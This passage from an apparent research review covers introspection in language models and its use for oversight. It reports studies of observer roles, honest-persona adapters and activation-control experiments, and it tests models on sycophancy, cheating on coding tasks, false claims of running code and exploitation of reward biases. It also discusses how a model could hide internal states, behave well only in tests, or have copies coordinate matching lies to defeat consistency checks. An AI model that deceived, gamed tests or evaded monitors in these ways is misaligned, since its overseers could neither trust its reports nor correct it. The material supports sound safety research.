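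The measurement's usefulness depends on what the model can already get from the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on a looped model's activations predicted whether its answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. But a language model fine-tuned to judge the same text did about as well across questions, so the looped model might get much of the same information by rereading its own work, without being given the probe's output.

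A better experiment would let a model use tools to inspect its current run during a task whose answer depends on an internal state, such as finding which of several sentences the researchers had disturbed. If the model does better with its own readings than with readings from an unrelated run, it is using them. To show that it uses them better than an outsider could, the model would also have to gain more from them than a sister model given the same conversation and readings.

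## Whether self-access helps or weakens oversight

If a model knows things about itself that people can't learn from the text of a conversation, an operator could use that knowledge to catch misconduct, but the model could also use it to hide misconduct. Researchers have tested the benefit fairly directly, while the support for the danger is still mostly argument.

### A separate role for questions about the assistant

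The simplest way to check an assistant is to ask it a follow-up question, but the answers are unreliable. In an example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The paper suggests that this may happen because standard training rewards accurate statements about the world but not about the model itself.

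Their study, from November 2026, adds a third speaking role, the observer, to the usual user and assistant. The operator can question the observer at any point in a conversation about what the assistant is going to do or has just done. The program keeps these exchanges out of the text the assistant sees, so they don't affect its next reply. In the example, the observer recognised that the claim about the code was false. Because the observer is a separate role, the researchers can reward its answers for accuracy alone, without also requiring it to be a pleasant assistant.

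Training has two stages, and in both the correct answers come from replies that the assistant gave. In the first stage, the observer learns to answer without reasoning. Half of the roughly 50,000 examples are predictions. The researchers sampled five replies to a prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions with answers that were supposed to fit at least four of them, such as which phrase the assistant would open with. For the other half, a hidden instruction gave the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The observer saw the reply but not the instruction, and had to answer questions such as whether the assistant had done what the user asked. In 15 per cent of these hidden-trait examples, the answer wrongly quoted a passage from a different reply.

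The second stage uses reinforcement learning and lets the observer reason first. In the multiple-choice questions, the wrong options describe what four other models wrote in response to the same prompt, so knowing how a typical assistant behaves is not enough. Other questions use Karvonen and colleagues' method of editing real prompts and ask how often a behaviour would occur after the edit. With p for the observer's estimate and y for the true share of replies, slightly smoothed, the reward is

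1 − (p − y)².

If the true share is 0.2, an estimate of 0.3 earns 0.99 and an estimate of 0.9 earns 0.51.

Both roles use the same weights, so training one can change the other. To limit this, the researchers alternated most of the observer's training with steps that pulled the assistant's replies back towards those of the original model.

### Scores on held-out tests

They then tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct, using conversations that the original Qwen model had written. In the sycophancy test, for example, a user shares a forum post by someone who did not tip for takeaway food, and says they think the person was wrong. The assistant agrees, although it had defended the person in 14 of 15 replies when the user gave no opinion. Its answer is a single word, so the observer can't see any sign of the pressure in it and has to judge whether the assistant would have answered differently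 without the user's opinion.

The other tests cover wrong answers to science questions after a user has mentioned a harmful purpose, cheating on coding tasks that have no honest solution, and false claims to have run code or to be human. The last test, called value leakage, covers numerical estimates that shift for irrelevant reasons. For example, the assistant might estimate the number of spots on all the world's giraffes, and the observer has to predict how the estimate would change if a high figure triggered a donation to a bad cause.

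| Who judges the conversation | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant, after the same kind of training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| The assistant, after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| An activation oracle | 0.796 |
| The original assistant, asked a follow-up question | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
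| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The observer's lead over honesty training is narrower than it appears in the table. With an added prompt asking for honest answers, the honesty-trained assistant's score rose to 0.884. The remaining gap came from the value leakage test, where the observer scored 0.890 and the assistant 0.767. Averaged over the other four tests, their scores were nearly equal.

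For sycophancy and value leakage, an operator could run the assistant again without the user's opinion or the donation, which is how the researchers found the correct answers. That took 20 replies for each forum post, so using the observer saves a lot of computation. But on these tests, the observer gives no information that the operator couldn't get another way.

### Rivals trained on the same data

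Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super were trained on the same examples as the observer and were given the same conversations, but had different weights. Both are larger than the Qwen model. If the training data alone explained the observer's success, both models should have scored nearly as well, but they scored far lower. The researchers take this as evidence that privileged access improves oversight.

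However, the rivals' scores are suspiciously low. GLM-5.3, which had no training on Qwen's behaviour, did much better than either. On the test of false claims to have run code or to be human, it scored 0.995 from the text alone, while Inkling-Small scored at most 0.63 and Nemotron at most 0.60 in the researchers' trials with different training settings. The evidence was in the transcript, so lack of access to Qwen's states can't explain why the rivals missed it. Perhaps they never learned to use the new role properly. The similarity objection also applies, since neither rival is a close relative of Qwen.

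Even a fair win over these rivals would not show that the observer reads the assistant's live states. The original model wrote the test conversations, and the observer read them later with slightly different weights. The observer had to compute its own activations from the text because it had none of the originals. Any advantage must therefore come from having weights close to the assistant's, which an operator can copy.

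Shared weights alone don't seem to be enough, though. The researchers also trained an activation oracle, which starts as a copy of Qwen, on the observer's first-stage data. On conversations written by the assistant after observer training, the oracle scored 0.817 and the observer scored 0.899. The oracle receives activations but not the text, so the observer may benefit from reading the conversation.

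The researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or has only learned to model the assistant's behaviour. They suggest testing this by changing the model's internal states directly, as in concept injection.

### Limits of the result

The observer's score of 0.907 is based on the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. When it reasons and then states a percentage, it scores 0.823, up from 0.719 before the second stage of training. Its reasoning also grew from about 600 to 1,700 tokens during that stage. GLM-5.3 scored 0.822 under the same conditions. The researchers think a stated percentage is too coarse to carry all the information in the probabilities. For now, an operator who can read only the observer's words does about as well by asking a strong outside model, although the observer is smaller and cheaper to run.

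The study covers one model, and the assistant did not reason before replying, so the study does not compare the observer with monitors that read a model's reasoning. Some tests were small. The one on cheating had 40 items from only 20 attempts at coding tasks. In every test, the observer chose between fixed answers, so the accuracy of its free-form explanations is unknown. The study also did not test the observer on a model with a hidden objective, the case that worries safety researchers most.

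If misconduct is rare, the observer would also be less useful in practice than its scores suggest. While building the test that used harmful purposes, the researchers found 73 cases in which the assistant changed its answer and 3,983 in which it did not, but they tested the observer on equal numbers of each. It scored 0.814, which would let an operator catch roughly 75 per cent of the false answers while wrongly flagging roughly 25 per cent of the honest ones. Applied to all the cases, those rates would produce about 55 correct flags and 996 false alarms, so only about one flag in 19 would be correct.

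### An assistant that became easier to monitor

Training the observer also made the assistant easier for other methods to monitor, which the researchers had not expected. They generated new test conversations with the trained assistant and repeated the comparison. The average score for follow-up questions rose most, from 0.776 to 0.892, almost as high as the observer's own score. The activation oracle's average rose from 0.796 to 0.849 and GLM-5.3's from 0.828 to 0.848. However, most methods got worse on the tests of cheating and false claims.

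The researchers offer three possible explanations. The assistant's misconduct may have become more obvious in the text, the observer's skill at reporting may have carried over to the assistant, or the assistant's activations may have become easier to read. GLM-5.3 was given only the text and improved least, which is some evidence against the first explanation. A comparison on sycophancy supports the third. The oracle's score stayed at 0.64 after honesty training but rose to 0.83 after observer training. However, each version of the assistant wrote its own test conversations, so some of these gains may only reflect easier cases.

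The assistant had changed too, despite the steps meant to prevent this. Its scores on standard ability tests stayed about the same, but its replies became shorter. Under pressure from a harmful purpose, it gave slightly fewer false answers, but 14 of the 29 questions it answered falsely were ones it had not answered falsely before. An operator who adds an observer to a finished assistant therefore has to evaluate the assistant again.

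### From sensing a state to concealing it

Lindsey warns that a model with real introspective awareness might recognise that its objectives differ from those its developers intended. It could then learn to hide the difference by selectively reporting, misrepresenting or obscuring its internal states. The fear is that a model would first detect a state, then learn to report it, control it and finally conceal it.

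A model can have some of these abilities without the others. It can conceal something in words without any control over its activations, as Gemma did when researchers told it to withhold answers that they could still read from its middle layers. It may also control a state without sensing it, which could explain how Lindsey's models strengthened their representation of a word on request. Self-access would add most to the danger if a model could tell which state revealed its misbehavior and change that state while continuing to misbehave, because only then would both its self-reports and outside readings fail.

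Binder and colleagues describe risks that don't require control over activations. One is greater situational awareness, such as a model's knowledge of whether it is being tested or serving real users. A model that knew a lot about its own knowledge and dispositions might work out how a company was evaluating it, even if the company kept its methods secret, and behave well only during tests.

Another risk is coordination between copies. Operators sometimes check a model by asking related questions in separate conversations and looking for contradictions. Two copies with different prompts could defeat this check if each worked out what the other would say and told a matching lie. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model has three possible false stories and would tell them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. If two copies choose independently, the chance that they tell the same story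 is

Σ p(i)² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

If each copy of a model can tell which story it is most likely to choose, and expects the other copy to choose the same one, their stories will match every time. This requires only modest self-knowledge, since models fine-tuned to predict themselves can already estimate the probabilities of some of their short answers.

The existing evidence is reassuring for the models tested. Self-prediction training did not clearly improve performance on Binder and colleagues' coordination tests, though they note that this doesn't rule out a later effect. Blandfort and Pawar's results also suggest a limit, since a model that can't predict how often it misbehaves would have difficulty planning around its own tendencies. Better self-knowledge could remove that limit, even if developers had trained it into the model to make oversight easier.

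### Testing the step to control

The step from sensing to control is the easiest part of this progression to test without waiting for a dangerous model. *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a September 2026 study, adapts an experiment on people. In the human version, a participant looks at a picture, such as a face, next to a circle whose size depends on their brain activity. They have to make the circle larger without knowing which kind of activity does so. In the study, language models repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns and tried to raise a probe's score. The sentence replaces the picture, and the score replaces the circle.

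The researchers argue that replacing the model's words with a set sentence, as the program did in Ji-An and colleagues' experiments, was not enough to rule out simpler strategies, because the activations could still reflect what the model had planned to write. The new design therefore gives the model no example sentences from which it could guess what the score measures.

The four models were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Fewer than half of the 120 comparisons gave a significant result in the expected direction. Truthfulness is probably the property that matters most to an overseer, and only 8 of the 40 comparisons for it gave such a result.

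Even the significant effects were small. The researchers measured the change in the probe's readings with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values, and every effect was below 0.5. If the readings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that a typical reading under one scoring rule is higher than 69 per cent of the readings under the opposite rule, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Such a shift would hide very little from an operator. The probes also classified only 73 per cent of test sentences correctly on average, so a change in their readings does not necessarily mean that the model represents truth or sentiment differently.

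The researchers conclude that models may be less able to hide their internal states than Ji-An and colleagues' results implied. They add that a model that fails this task may still have the ability, and that a future model's success would be an early warning. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (October 2026), however, found slight control in a few models. It concludes that this control might not yet threaten activation monitoring but should be tracked as models develop.

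In these experiments, the model was instructed to raise its score and saw the result after every turn. In ordinary use, operators don't have to provide the instruction or the feedback. But tools meant to improve a model's self-knowledge by showing it readings of its own activations would give it the same kind of feedback. An operator who wants to use those readings for oversight has good reason to keep them from the model.

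### Keeping the reporter separate

The observer study provides some evidence for a separate reporting role. When the researchers trained the assistant to answer the questions, it was less accurate than the observer, and one of its faults became harder to detect. The activation oracle's score for spotting false claims to have run code fell from 0.858 to 0.684, whereas with a separate observer it was 0.854. The researchers don't know why this happened.

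In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) separate the two roles more completely. They train an "honest persona" in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the program can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the main model replies, so its training can't affect the reply. The program then switches it on, the persona reviews the reply, and the program deletes the review from the conversation.

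They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that exploits invented biases in reward models, much like the version of Haiku 3.5 described earlier. Its developers had also trained it to deny doing so, and when it reviewed its own replies without the adapter, it never admitted exploiting a bias. The persona caught 96.6 per cent of the replies that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3 per cent of the others. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, reviewing the same replies from outside, caught 46.1 per cent and cleared 98.3 per cent. The persona often named the bias too, writing in one review that it had included a country's population because its reward model favoured such details.

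None of the persona's training examples contained the invented biases, so it must have got its information about them from the model it was attached to. Such access is useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. But the difference in scores exaggerates the benefit of access, because the persona was trained as a reviewer and the ordinary Llama model was not.

The persona's knowledge seems to come mainly from the weights rather than from a record of what the model computed while replying. A persona that read the main model's stored activations unchanged had an overall accuracy of 85 to 87 per cent, while one that reprocessed the whole conversation with the adapter on reached 96 per cent. Part of the difference may be due to training, since the first version can't learn to process the earlier text differently. But the persona could also list many of the biases in an empty conversation,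 where there was no earlier reply to draw on.

The method was poor at detecting made-up statistics unless the persona had been trained on that fault, perhaps because the model does not represent an invented statistic as false. Most of the results come from one altered model, and Dietz and colleagues have not tested the persona on a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Complete separation protects the assistant from side effects, but it also rules out the kind of improvement that observer training brought.

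### Keeping the reports out of training

The researchers who built the observer advise developers against penalising the assistant whenever the observer, even an accurate one, reports misconduct, because the penalties could teach the assistant to evade the observer.

An invented example shows how. Suppose an honest attempt at a task earns 0.6 points and cheating earns 1. The developer subtracts half of the observer's estimated probability of cheating, which is 0 for the honest attempt. If the observer gives the cheating attempt a probability of 0.9, its reward is

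1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55,

and honesty pays better. But if some change in the assistant lowers the observer's estimate to 0.2, cheating earns 0.9. Training strengthens whatever earns more, so it would favour that change, whether or not the assistant had any idea that it was hiding something. The danger is greater when the two roles share weights, because the same training can alter the observer directly.

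Dietz and colleagues cite an approach from OpenAI that avoids part of this problem. The model writes a confession after its main answer, and the developer rewards the confession's honesty separately from task performance, so confessing doesn't reduce the model's reward for the task.

Developers can still use an observer's reports to block an action or call in a person. But if they keep adjusting the assistant's training until the reports show no problems, they apply the same pressure more slowly.

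### Outside readings as a check

If models become better at introspection, Lindsey expects that interpretability researchers may mainly build "lie detectors" to test what models report about themselves. An operator would then use a self-report to decide what to look for, and read the activations to help confirm or refute the report.

The observer study gives some reason to use both methods. Activation oracles were better than the observer at predicting features of a reply before the assistant had written it. They answered 71 per cent of 489 questions correctly, against the observer's 63 per cent, though their training had included similar predictions. The two methods also had different weaknesses. The observer scored 0.985 on cheating but only 0.814 on false answers after a harmful purpose. An oracle scored 0.808 on cheating and 0.914 on false answers, but it was tested on conversations the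 assistant wrote after observer training.

A second check helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Suppose the observer misses 10 per cent of misconduct and an outside reading misses 20 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, only 2 per cent will get past both. If the reading also misses everything the observer misses, the combination catches no more than the observer alone.

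An observer and an oracle that both start as copies of the assistant may well share some blind spots. The observer's developers also worry that if training gave the assistant bad aims, the observer might inherit them through the shared weights. An operator can measure how often the two methods make the same errors only on cases where the truth is already known, and those cases are unlikely to include misconduct that both methods miss.
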